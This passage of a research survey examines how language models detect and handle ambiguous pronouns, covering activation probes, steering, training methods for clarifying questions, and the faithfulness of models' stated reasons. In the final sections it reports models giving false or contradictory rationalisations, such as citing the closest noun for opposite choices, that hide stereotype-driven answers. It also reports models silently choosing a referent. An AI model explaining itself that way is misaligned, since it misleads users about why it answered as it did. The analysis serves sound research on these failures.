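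They also occur on very few tokens. When a special start marker precedes the text, one of them sits on that marker, as Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, found for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. If a fixed value M occurs on one token and the others are close to zero, the average over the question is roughly

h̄₂₀₇₀ ≈ M / T.

If M were, say, 300, the average would be 30 for a 10-token question and 25 for a 12-token question. The supposed ambiguity neuron would then be measuring question length. The layer order is also consistent with this explanation, since Mistral's large values form in the second layer and the probes reached nearly full accuracy before the fifth.

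This doesn't prove that length explains the result. Other tokens can also carry large values, and the full probes use thousands of neurons. The probes based on one to three neurons also correctly classified 88.7% to 98.5% of 1,000 trivia questions as clear. But trivia questions are often long and detailed, so a length detector might pass the same check. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length would be more convincing.

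The large values also complicate the steering results. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from about 69% to 37%. Changing a neuron that carries such values could disturb a model's answers for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

### Probes that beat the surface text

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared probes with a simple classifier that used only the words. They tested six open models, mostly from recent families such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, on unanswerable questions rather than ambiguous ones. They scored each classifier by the probability that it would rank a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, where 0.5 is chance.

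In one collection, each question appears twice, once with a passage containing a fact needed to answer it and once with a similar passage that lacks the fact. The word classifier scored 0.48 on this collection, while probes trained on a different collection scored 0.84 to 0.90. The activations therefore carried information about whether the passage answered the question, beyond what the individual words provided.

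On a collection of questions that nobody can answer, however, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, the word classifier alone scored 0.94. In conversations where the user gradually supplied the details of a task, probes did no better than the word classifier once the team compared turns at the same point in the conversation. A high probe score can thus come from a difference in meaning or from wording, depending on how researchers built the questions.

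The study by Karamolegkou and colleagues accidentally includes the same kind of check. Its probes reached 90% or more near the end of the telescope sentences, but they also reached 60% to 70% at the first noun and verb. At that point a left-to-right model has not yet processed "telescope" or "book", the word that determines whether the sentence is ambiguous. The early scores must come from something else, perhaps different opening words or unequal numbers of ambiguous and clear sentences, and this may have raised the later scores too.

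### Information a model carries but may not use

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the model uses the information it detects. In Karamolegkou and colleagues' study, probes reached 85% to 90% at the last token of the prompt, from which the model begins its answer. The information was available there, yet the answers were no better than chance. The model may have noticed the ambiguity in a weak sense without saying so, but the results fit equally well if the information has no effect on what it writes.

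Hanna and Mueller's *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) comes closest to testing whether a model's later answer uses a representation it formed earlier. They studied openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the subject of a new clause, as in "the bill was…". They broke the model's activations into features, many of which people could interpret, and measured how removing each feature changed the probability of the next word.

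Most of the important features favoured one reading, but some favoured the other, so the models gave weight to both at once. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, the models did not reuse those features to answer. A model can therefore represent two readings at first and still compute its later answer separately, so it can be partly true that it noticed the ambiguity without saying so and partly true that it worked out the ambiguity only when asked. The models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, were very small by current standards, and the features only partly explained Pythia's behaviour.

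A study from November 2026 is closer to ambiguous pronouns, because its ambiguity concerns who a phrase refers to. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiSteer*, tested three open models that answer questions about images. One question was "What is the man holding?", about a picture with several men. The team avoided using earlier abstentions to find the steering vector. They gave each model the same question with two different replies, one that acknowledged the ambiguity and one that chose a single man, and averaged the difference in activations over N examples:

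v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

In the layers the team steered, this direction separated the two kinds of reply with at least 99.2% accuracy. But adding it to the activations had little effect on its own. On one of the two datasets, every model asked for clarification in less than 20% of its replies to ambiguous questions. Qwen3-VL asked in 3% of replies with steering alone, 44% with only an instruction to ask if the referent was unclear, and 92% with both.

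The combination also produced unnecessary questions about clear images, and on average the models handled only 59.0% of all cases appropriately. The team then used a probe to decide whether to steer towards or away from acknowledging ambiguity, which raised the average to 77.0%. The probe read Qwen3-VL's activations even when it set the steering direction for the other two models, so their improvement doesn't show that they had registered the ambiguity themselves.

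### What a test on pronouns would require

The closely matched AmbiCoref pairs would suit such a test. Researchers could record a model's activations at the end of each sentence, before asking anything, and check whether a probe can tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones when their verbs were absent from its training data. The probe should also outperform a classifier given only the words and the sentence length.

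If a probe finds a signal of ambiguity before the model is questioned, researchers could remove that signal and ask the neutral question "Who could 'she' refer to?" If the model stopped naming both people for ambiguous sentences but still answered correctly for clear ones, its admission would have depended on something it registered before the question. If it still named both, it was probably either working out the second reading after the question or using an earlier signal that the probe missed.

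## When should a model ask, and can it be trained to?

A model should ask what the user meant when the risk of a wrong guess outweighs the inconvenience of a question. Under the rewards used in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026), a model should ask whenever its best guess is less than 95% likely to be right. Training can make small models ask about most ambiguous requests, but the trained models either ask about many clear requests too or learned in a setting that made ambiguity easy to spot.

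### Four ways to respond

If a user asks who was late and the model answers "the nurse" without mentioning the ambiguity, the user adopts the model's assumption without knowing it made one. If the user is writing an attendance report, the report may blame the wrong person. Later replies may build on the same assumption, which leaves more to correct when someone notices the mistake. Flagging the ambiguity lets the user decide, and the user often knows more about the situation than the model.

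Many ambiguities are harmless. A model can correct the spelling of the sentence about the doctor and the nurse without knowing who was late. The Minecraft builders in Madge and colleagues' study rarely asked about ambiguous references, and many of those references caused no trouble. Every question also takes time, and users who see a warning on every pronoun will probably learn to ignore them.

A model that meets an ambiguity has four options:

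| Option | Possible reply to "who was late?" | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Is there anything else in the text that shows which of them was late?" | The user gets nothing until they reply |
| Answer and state the assumption | "The nurse, assuming the doctor was calling to find out where she was." | The user has to notice the assumption and correct it if it is wrong |
| Answer under each reading | "The nurse, if the doctor was chasing her, or the doctor, if she was calling to warn of a delay." | The reply gets long when there are many readings |
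| Commit silently | "The nurse." | The user doesn't know that the model made a choice |

Asking the user is not always best, even when the ambiguity matters. Users can explain a sentence they wrote, but someone trying to work out from another person's message who was late can't tell the model the answer. The most useful reply in that case is that the message doesn't make it clear. Answering under each reading suits questions better than actions, since an agent told to "email her" should not email both women the word could refer to.

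### What developers want

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) calls for the company's models to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and to avoid unreasonable assumptions about what a user "really" wants. The model therefore has to judge which ambiguities are genuine.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version had a section headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists this section as a guideline, the kind of rule that context can most easily override. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To prevent such errors, OpenAI wanted models to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and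 to ask "as appropriate".

OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from it in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may rely on priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the person correct them. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version also says models should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous question if they can, and seek clarification as needed.

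OpenAI's guidance thus includes every option in the table except silent commitment. According to Infobae, the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

### What a question is worth

Phrases like "as appropriate" don't settle when a question is worth its cost. Khebour and Krishnaswamy made the decision precise by giving a model 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducting 0.1 for each question. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, guessing is worth on average

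p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

If one question is certain to settle the matter, asking and then answering is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Asking is therefore better when

2p − 1 < 0.9, which means p < 0.95.

A guess between two equally likely referents is worth 0. If the nurse is 70% likely to have been the one who was late, naming her is worth 0.4, less than half the value of asking. Even at 90%, naming her is worth only 0.8.

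The 95% threshold depends on rewards the researchers chose, not on a measurement of how much questions bother people. If the penalty for asking a question is c points, the threshold is 1 − c/2. With a penalty of 0.5, the model should ask only when its best guess is less than 75% likely to be right.

The cost of an error matters too. If a question costs 0.1 and a wrong answer costs L points, asking pays when

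p < (0.9 + L) / (1 + L).

The threshold rises to 99% if a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as in the original scoring, and falls to 90% if a wrong answer loses none.

Real users may also give vague replies. If a question settles the matter with probability s and otherwise leaves the model where it was, asking at a cost of 0.1 pays when

s > 0.05 / (1 − p).

When two referents are equally likely, a clarifying question is worth asking even if it has only slightly more than a 10% chance of resolving the ambiguity. When the model's best guess is 90% likely to be right, that chance has to be more than 50%.

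Khebour and Krishnaswamy's model could not answer and then accept a correction, because the conversation ended as soon as it gave an answer. In an ordinary chat, the user can often put a mistake right. Suppose a model states its assumption, and correcting a wrong one costs the user 0.1 points, the same as answering a question. The reply is then worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.9 = 0.9 + 0.1p.

That is more than the 0.9 for asking, because the user has to act only when the guess was wrong. This advantage disappears if the user overlooks the assumption or the model has already deleted the files.

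### Why training may favour guessing

Models ask few clarifying questions, which is puzzling if these questions are so useful. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) conjectures that this is because the conversations in models' training data contain few of them, but leaves the conjecture for others to investigate.

Another explanation is how people rate replies during training. Developers often ask raters which of two replies is better, then train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. A rater who sees only the next reply may prefer "the nurse" to a question, because the question has not yet helped anyone. Khebour and Krishnaswamy mention this as a possible cause, drawing on earlier work that includes a 2025 paper by Zhang, Knox and Choi, who judge a reply by simulating later turns of the conversation.

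The same points system shows how much difference this could make. Naming the nurse with 70% confidence is worth 0.4 points and asking a question is worth −0.1 if only the first reply is scored. The question is worth 0.9 if scoring happens at the end of the conversation.

Many tests have a similar effect because they give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess between two people then scores half a point on average, while "the sentence doesn't specify" scores nothing. Shore and colleagues suspected that such incentives explain why models flag so few ambiguous pronouns. Recent models' high scores on BBQ, which gives credit for "cannot be determined", fit this account, but they could also be high because BBQ lists that answer as an option.

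The arithmetic shows what each way of scoring favours, but not that these incentives caused any commercial model not to ask about ambiguity. Showing that would require training the same model with and without the incentives. Experiments with small models come closer to such a test.

### Prompting a model to ask

The earliest method, CLAM (short for "clarify if ambiguous"), needed no training. It shows the model several questions labeled as ambiguous or not, then uses the probability the model gives to "True" as a score for how ambiguous a new question is. If the score is high, a second prompt makes the model write a clarifying question. After the user replies, the model answers the original question.

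Kuhn and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models using 200 pairs of trivia questions. They made some of the ambiguous versions by replacing a name with a pronoun, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second language model played the user and was given the original question.

The scoring multiplied the credit for a correct answer by 0.8 if the model had asked about a clear question. The older of the two models did worse throughout, and these are the scores for the newer one, text-davinci-002:

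| Method | Score with the penalty | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of ambiguity | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Instruction to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| Always ask | 48.25 | 53.50 |
| CLAM | 54.40 | 54.75 |

A plain instruction helped little, while always asking did nearly as well as CLAM when unnecessary questions weren't penalized. CLAM's advantage came mostly from not asking for clarification when the question was already clear. These ambiguities were unusually easy to detect, since the "she" in "Where in England was she born?" has no antecedent. The sentence about the doctor and the nurse is harder because it has two possible antecedents, and a model can choose either without anything seeming to be missing.

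### Learning when to ask in a simulated shop

In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's test, a customer in a shop referred to an item, for example by asking "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets were on display. The model received the conversation and a list of the items the customer could mean. It could ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position before naming an item. A scripted customer answered every question correctly.

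The test had 1,701 clear references and 782 ambiguous ones. All the methods used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024:

| Method | Asked about ambiguous references | Asked about clear references | Named the right item | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no instructions about asking | 26.1% | 51.9% | 78.2% | 0.486 |
| Untrained, told to answer at once | 0% | 0% | 79.2% | 0.584 |
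| Untrained, always asks one question | 100% | 100% | 89.2% | 0.684 |
| Untrained, asks if confidence is below 60% | 59.8% | 0% | 84.5% | 0.646 |
| Trained by imitation | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.938 |
| BACE | 99.9% | 0% | 99.2% | 0.940 |

Without training or instructions, the model asked questions twice as often when a reference was clear as when it was ambiguous, but most of its questions weren't requests for clarification. In one reply, it gave the price of "the jeans you're asking about" and offered to add them to the cart. The researchers' rules counted that offer as a question, although the model had already chosen a pair of jeans without saying so.

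Always asking one question scored higher than never asking, even though about two thirds of the references were clear, because the penalty for each question was only 0.1 points. If the penalty had been more than 0.2 points, never asking would have scored higher.

The confidence-based policy did not trigger a question for about 40% of the ambiguous references. The 95% rule depends on the probability that the guess is right, and a model whose confidence comes from a stereotype will overestimate that probability.

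For the imitation method, the researchers wrote a program that was given the right item and always asked the question that best narrowed down the candidates, then trained the model to copy the program's decisions. BACE keeps that trained model fixed and adds a small component that chooses between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer. The component learns from the points earned and uses a running list of the items still possible.

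The near-perfect asking rates are weak evidence that models recognise ambiguity in language, because a model could decide whether to ask just by checking the length of a list. Clear references came with a list of exactly one item, and ambiguous references usually came with several. After training on only 150 examples, the model made this decision almost perfectly. BACE also mostly learned a simple rule, to ask as long as more than one item remained, which matched more than 99% of its decisions.

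Stopping after the right number of questions was harder. When two questions were necessary, the imitation model asked exactly two in 89.1% of cases and BACE in 85.3%. In the 48 cases that needed at least three, BACE asked the right number 83.3% of the time and the imitation model 66.7%. The researchers also trained the imitation model further with two standard reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries out replies and learns from the rewards. Both methods made it worse at these longer cases, usually because it gave its answer when it still had one more question to ask.

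### Rewarding questions that help

A model also has to ask a useful question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example from PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables. The user asked for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", and the simulated user repeated the request. After training, the model asked which period the user meant and then gave the right figure.

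The training method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for a correct final answer and adds two further rewards. One measures how much the user's reply helped. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer y* with the reply and without it, and the reward is proportional to

log P(y* | conversation with the reply) − log P(y* | conversation without it).

If the reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the difference in log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. The difference is 0 if the reply only repeats the request and the probability stays at 0.3.

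The other reward depends on whether people had labeled the question ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear question directly.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions. The last column measures how far the words of the final answer overlap with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

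| Training | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Gap (points) | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to choose between asking and answering | 32.9% | 41.0% | −8.1 | 0.481 |
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 | 0.683 |
| Final answer and helpful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 | 0.736 |
| Final answer and ambiguity labels | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 | 0.744 |
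| All three rewards | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 | 0.795 |

The model learned when to ask mainly from the ambiguity labels. Rewarding helpful replies improved the answers but barely changed the gap once the labels were in use.

These results bear on the idea that models guess because raters see only one reply. The version rewarded only for its final answer could earn that reward after a full conversation, so training could in principle reinforce clarifying questions that led to correct answers. It still asked about only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions, so scoring whole conversations was not enough to make it ask often in this case. One likely reason is that the model never asked before this stage of training, so it had few chances to discover that asking could increase its reward.

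Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions in that proportion, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 (26.0%) of the 840 clear ones, so about 61% of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

The model asked for clarification less often on two sets of general knowledge questions that it had not trained on, doing so for 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be partly chance. They used GPT-4o to play a cooperative user who knew what the question meant. The ambiguities in PACIFIC come from missing details such as a year, rather than from pronouns.

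### Training a model to answer under each reading

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list the possible readings of a question with an answer for each. Their method, IntentRL, is more relevant to pronouns because most of the ambiguities in Abg-CoQA, one of its test sets, concern what an expression refers to. In one example, a passage names several states that ruled Silesia. After a question about Bohemia's rule, the user asks, "What other state ruled it?" "Other state" could mean the ruler before Bohemia, the one after it or a later one.

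For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall, the share of the valid answers that the model gives. For a clear question, it is precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, so a model that gives the right answer and one wrong answer gets half the full reward.

The team trained a small open model, Qwen3 4B, and another language model judged its answers:

| Method | Ambiguous questions: valid answers found | Ambiguous questions: all valid answers found | Clear questions: right answer included | Clear questions: share of answers that were right |
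|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, Qwen3 4B | 62.3% | 45.5% | 77.7% | 40.6% |
| Prompting alone, Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | 66.2% | 50.4% | 82.1% | 47.2% |
| Training on example answers | 48.1% | 20.3% | 77.6% | 70.6% |
| IntentRL | 78.1% | 61.0% | 90.9% | 40.7% |

IntentRL found more of the valid answers than a model nearly 60 times its size. But it did not reduce the number of spurious answers to clear questions, even though the reward penalised them. Fewer than half of its answers to clear questions were right, about the same as before training. The team had repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, which may have encouraged the model to list extra readings. In the test set, clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones by more than seven to one.

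Saparina and Lapata argue that offering too many interpretations is safer than silently choosing a wrong one. That is reasonable when an error would be serious and the list is short. For everyday questions, readers would often have to sort through wrong answers even though the question was clear.

IntentRL did better at turning requests into database queries. On clear requests, 74.7% of its queries were right, up from 18.8% before training. The researchers could check each query by running it, which made the reward more reliable than one based on comparing the wording of answers.

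### Does ambiguity depend on the model?

The shop test, CIGAsk and IntentRL all rely on data that gives each input the same label, ambiguous or clear, for every model. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, propose that the label should depend on the model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of valid answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can supply.

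They derive a rule from the second number. A model should abstain if it can supply no valid answer, give the answer if it can supply one, and ask if it can supply two or more.

The team's method estimates the number of valid answers by first having the model list every plausible one. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer would be correct, then answers the new question several times. The method keeps the answer if the model reliably returns to it. It found the set of valid answers more accurately than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-5.5, it recovered exactly the right set for only 19.9% of AmbigQA questions, partly because AmbigQA's answer lists contain errors and omissions.

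The rule rightly allows for the fact that a model can't offer answers it doesn't know, but it can leave the user worse off. A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", and a user who meant the 1967 film would get a wrong answer with no warning. A better reply would name the 2016 film, which adds only a few words and requires no knowledge of the earlier one. A model may also know that an earlier film exists without knowing who voiced the snake, and could then ask which film the user meant. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer, as well as purely linguistic ambiguity that it detects but doesn't resolve.

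The method has a different limit with ambiguous pronouns. Both possible answers to "who was late?" are in the sentence, so almost any model can supply them. Even a model that always picks the nurse because of a stereotype could answer that the doctor was late if it were told that "she" is the doctor. If it listed both people when asked for every plausible answer, the method would count two answers, and under the rule the model should ask. That count would not show whether the second reading had played any part when the model first answered "the nurse".

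## Do the reasons models give for their pronoun choices hold up?

Many of the reasons models give for their pronoun choices do not hold up. Some of the grammatical reasons models gave in 2023 were false, and one model gave the same reason for two opposite choices, even though no single rule could have led to both. A 2026 study of slightly newer open models contains similar cases, in which models changed their reasons when only the pronoun changed.

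### The reasons in 720 replies

Kotek and colleagues never asked a model why it had chosen one person. The reasons came in replies to their second question, whether "she" or "he" could refer to the other person instead. Two of the researchers independently gave each reply one of seven labels, then discussed any disagreements. The table paraphrases one reply of each type and shows how many of each model's 180 replies got that label:

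| Type | Example | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | "He" is the doctor, but the pronoun has more than one possible antecedent | 19 | 49 | 28 | 147 | 243 |
| Context | "He" is the doctor, who had a duty to be at the morning shift | 60 | 61 | 25 | 19 | 165 |
| Gender bias | "She" is the nurse, the only female person in the sentence | 28 | 26 | 24 | 11 | 89 |
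| Subject | "He" is most likely the doctor, the subject of the first part | 38 | 23 | 17 | 0 | 78 |
| None | "She" is the nurse, because "nurse" is the antecedent | 5 | 6 | 66 | 0 | 77 |
| Object | "She" is the nurse, because it comes right after "nurse" | 26 | 15 | 18 | 0 | 59 |
| Confused | "She" can't be the groundskeeper, because the sentence mentions the groundskeeper separately from the florist | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

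In 147 replies, Model 4 explained how both readings could arise, although its first reply had almost always named one person without comment. Model 3 most often just repeated its answer.

A model could accept the other reading and still defend its own. Model 1 accepted the other reading about 115 times by answering "yes" to the second question, but only 19 of its replies were labeled "ambiguous". At least 87 of the 115 or so replies gave a reason from context, grammar or gender, even if every reply labeled "ambiguous", "none" or "confused" was among them. One such reply said that "he" could in theory be the nurse, but that this was highly unlikely.

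The two grammatical types, subject and object, account for 137 of the 720 replies (19%). The paper reports their share of the explanations as over 20%, which would be right if the researchers excluded the 77 replies without an explanation (137 of 643 is 21%).

Not all of the 137 replies were false. Readers tend to take a pronoun to refer to the subject, so a reply that "he" is "most likely" the doctor for that reason is defensible. Kotek and colleagues object to the replies that said grammar determines who the pronoun refers to, because it doesn't in any of their sentences. They did not publish separate counts for the cautious and the categorical replies.

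The gender-based reasons were more obviously false. Some treated "nurse" or "flight attendant" as a female noun, and others claimed that "he" agrees in gender with "research scientist". One reply said that "she" could refer to the research scientist in a different sentence, but the new sentence it gave used "he". Another reply added a husband for a fashion model so that "he" could refer to him, without mentioning that the fashion model might be a man, and no reply added a wife.

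Yet these reasons may be more faithful than the grammatical ones. The sentence doesn't indicate that the nurse is a woman, but the models chose as if it did. Grading the explanations only for accuracy would penalize the replies that came closest to revealing the stereotype.

### The same reason for opposite choices

In Kotek and colleagues' clearest example, a teaching assistant reminds a professor that "he" won't be able to go home until the grading is done. The model took "he" to be the professor, but when the pronoun was "she", it chose the teaching assistant. Both times it explained that the pronoun refers to the closest noun.

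"Professor" comes two words before the pronoun and "assistant" five words before it. If d is the distance in words, a model that follows the closest noun picks whichever noun has the smaller d. In both sentences,

d(professor) = 2 and d(assistant) = 5,

so the rule gives "the professor" both times. Measuring closeness differently, for example by grammatical structure, would not help, because the sentences are identical apart from the pronoun. To reach "the teaching assistant", the model would first have to rule out "professor". Kotek and colleagues point out that only gender could do that, and "professor" has no grammatical gender in English.

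The answer therefore changed with the pronoun, although the stated reason implies it should have stayed the same. This means the explanations fail the counterfactual test described earlier.

The grammatical mistake alone would be much weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model that really chose the closest noun would make the same mistake when explaining its choice faithfully. But such a model would have chosen the professor in both sentences.

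The explanation for "she" must be wrong, since it names the wrong noun as the closest. The explanation for "he" could be accurate, but then the model used different rules for the two pronouns while giving the same reason for both.

Another reply about the "he" sentence also chose the professor, but explained that "the professor" is the subject. It is the object, so choosing the subject would have meant choosing the teaching assistant. The two replies gave the same answer for different reasons. Kotek and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations are often rationalisations.

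Reasons from context can fail in the same way. The doctor's duty to be at the morning shift is a plausible reason to think the doctor was late, but it applies equally when the pronoun is "she". The paper doesn't report how often models dropped such a reason when the pronoun changed, which would be useful to know because context was the most common kind of reason apart from ambiguity.

### Could chance or confusion explain the contradiction?

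The answers about the professor came from separate sessions, and a model's answers vary somewhat at random. The consistency figures show how much. If a model names one of the two people with probability p, three answers all match with probability 1 − 3p(1 − p), and two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). The models gave three matching answers for 90% of the sentences, so on average

2p(1 − p) = ⅔ × (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.067.

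Two runs of an identical sentence would therefore have given different answers about 7% of the time. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for different answers in a pair picked in advance, but Kotek and colleagues picked this one afterwards. Their sentences formed 30 pairs that differed only in the pronoun, or 120 across the four models. With one run of each sentence, chance alone would produce different answers in about eight of those 120 pairs.

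The overall pattern is better evidence against chance. The models tended to follow the stereotype with both pronouns, whereas random variation would not favour either kind of job. However, this pattern does not show how often a model gave the same reason for opposite choices. The paper prints one such pair, which it attributes to a single unnamed model, and does not count others.

The model might also be applying a closest-noun rule but misjudging which noun is closest, in which case its explanation would correctly describe the rule. This is not far-fetched for a model that called "the professor" the subject. But such mistakes should be about as common with "he" as with "she". To produce the overall pattern, the model would have to misjudge distance mainly when the closest noun went against the stereotype, which would mean that gender was affecting the choice.

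A noun's position had no significant effect on the models' choices, but this is weaker evidence against the grammatical reasons than it seems. The models cited the subject 78 times and the object 59 times, so the two preferences would have nearly cancelled out even if every one of those reasons had been genuine. A more informative test would take only the replies that cited the closest noun and check whether the answer stayed the same when the pronoun changed.

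Kotek and colleagues also acknowledge that they infer the stereotype from a pattern of choices, and that something else correlated with the jobs could be responsible. The contradiction holds whatever the real cause is. Only the pronoun differed, so the cause must depend on the pronoun. It can't be closeness, which stays the same when the pronoun changes.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tests more directly whether a job affects the pronoun choice, by replacing the job with a neutral word such as "person". In this related task, Llama 3.1 8B had to fill a gap with a male or female pronoun, and the prompt told it to avoid stereotypes about professions. In one sentence, a client calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "___ service and products".

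When the model gave its single most likely reply, it chose the stereotypical pronoun 4.8 percentage points more often with the profession than without it, so the profession influenced some choices. The model's reasoning also acknowledged the profession correspondingly more often. When the team instead took the majority answer from 16 sampled replies, the acknowledgements did not increase as much as the answers changed.

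The 2023 replies can also be read more charitably. Nobody asked the models why they had chosen someone, so "she refers to the closest noun" may be a claim about the sentence rather than a description of how the model chose. It would then be a justification, and faithfulness would be the wrong standard for judging it. But a justification that supports the professor in one session and the assistant in another is still a poor one, and most users would probably take it as the reason for the answer.

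### When only the pronoun changes

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* has more pairs of this kind, with more repetitions. Its WinoBias sentences contain learner mistakes, and each comes in two versions that differ only in the pronoun. Each model answered ten times per sentence and reasoned step by step before answering, so these reasons are chains of thought, not post-hoc explanations.

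| Model | Situation in the sentence | Pronoun | Usual answer | Reason in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | A cleaner eats more than a laborer because one of them works harder | she | cleaner (8 of 10) | "She" is the subject, who works harder |
| | | he | laborer (9 of 10) | Laborers typically work harder |
| Qwen2.5-14B | A CEO and a writer discuss how one of them would like a story written | he | CEO (10 of 10) | Writers are more likely to receive instructions than to give them |
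| | | she | writer (9 of 10) | The writer is responsible for writing the story |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A lawyer thanks a nurse for somebody's meticulous concern | her | nurse (8 of 10) | "Her" describes the nurse's concern |
| | | his | lawyer (10 of 10) | The concern belongs to the subject, the lawyer |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | A carpenter stops a housekeeper and helps somebody | her | housekeeper (10 of 10) | The carpenter is the one helping |
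| | | him | carpenter (8 of 10) | "Housekeeper" typically refers to a woman and "carpenter" to a man |

Only the first answer in each pair is right. Without the learner mistakes, all four models answered correctly ten times out of ten on the versions they later got wrong.

Only Mistral's reasoning mentioned gender. The other three models gave reasons about jobs or sentence structure that apply equally to both pronouns. For example, if laborers typically work harder than cleaners, that is true whichever pronoun the sentence uses. The researchers call this kind of reason a role heuristic, but a model that relied on roles alone would have given the same answer for both pronouns.

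Because the reasoning came first, it may well have influenced the answer. A model that has just written that laborers work harder is likely to answer "the laborer". But the reasoning does not explain why the model cited laborers' typical work when the pronoun was "he" and the grammatical subject when it was "she".

Each sentence was answered ten times, so chance probably doesn't explain any one of these pairs, although the researchers selected them as illustrations. The overall results show the same pattern: at the highest rate of mistakes, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.8 percentage points when the right answer fit the stereotype and by 8.7 to 11.3 points when it went against it. The study did not count how often each kind of reason occurred. Its models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters.

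Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, did count the kinds of reasoning models used, but on multiple-choice questions about gender rather than pronouns. The right answer was always that the text doesn't say. The team labeled 257 chains of thought by hand, then trained classifiers to label 27,308 more from five open models.

Several patterns accompanied biased answers, including explicitly biased statements, answers that conflicted with the reasoning before them, and reasoning that exploited the grammar of the prompt. The classifier for the last pattern was less accurate than the team had aimed for. Coherent reasoning was about as common before biased answers as before unbiased ones, so checking a model's reasoning only for sexist remarks or faulty logic will miss many biased answers.

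No published study appears to have classified the reasons that leading models of 2026 give for their pronoun choices. Shore and colleagues counted the explanations that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 volunteered but did not report how many were correct.

The nearest evidence on newer models comes from a different task, judging the age of a text's author. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on this task, then told them the right answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. In 603 sessions, only four explanations attributed mistakes to the text or the set-up. The model that described the bias most fluently was also the one most affected by it. Since the models had been told the right answer, they could have worked out a convincing diagnosis from it without knowing how they had judged the text.

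### Do people do any better?

People also give reasons that did not influence their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passersby picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

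In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer Tide when later asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide is the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Across eight such cues, memorising the words raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%, but the students almost never mentioned the words in their explanations.

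Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people in these situations explain their choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing what did. In one experiment, removing passages from an extract of a novel made no detectable difference to its emotional impact. Readers of the full extract still reported that the passages had increased the impact, and people who had not read the passages predicted almost exactly the same effect.

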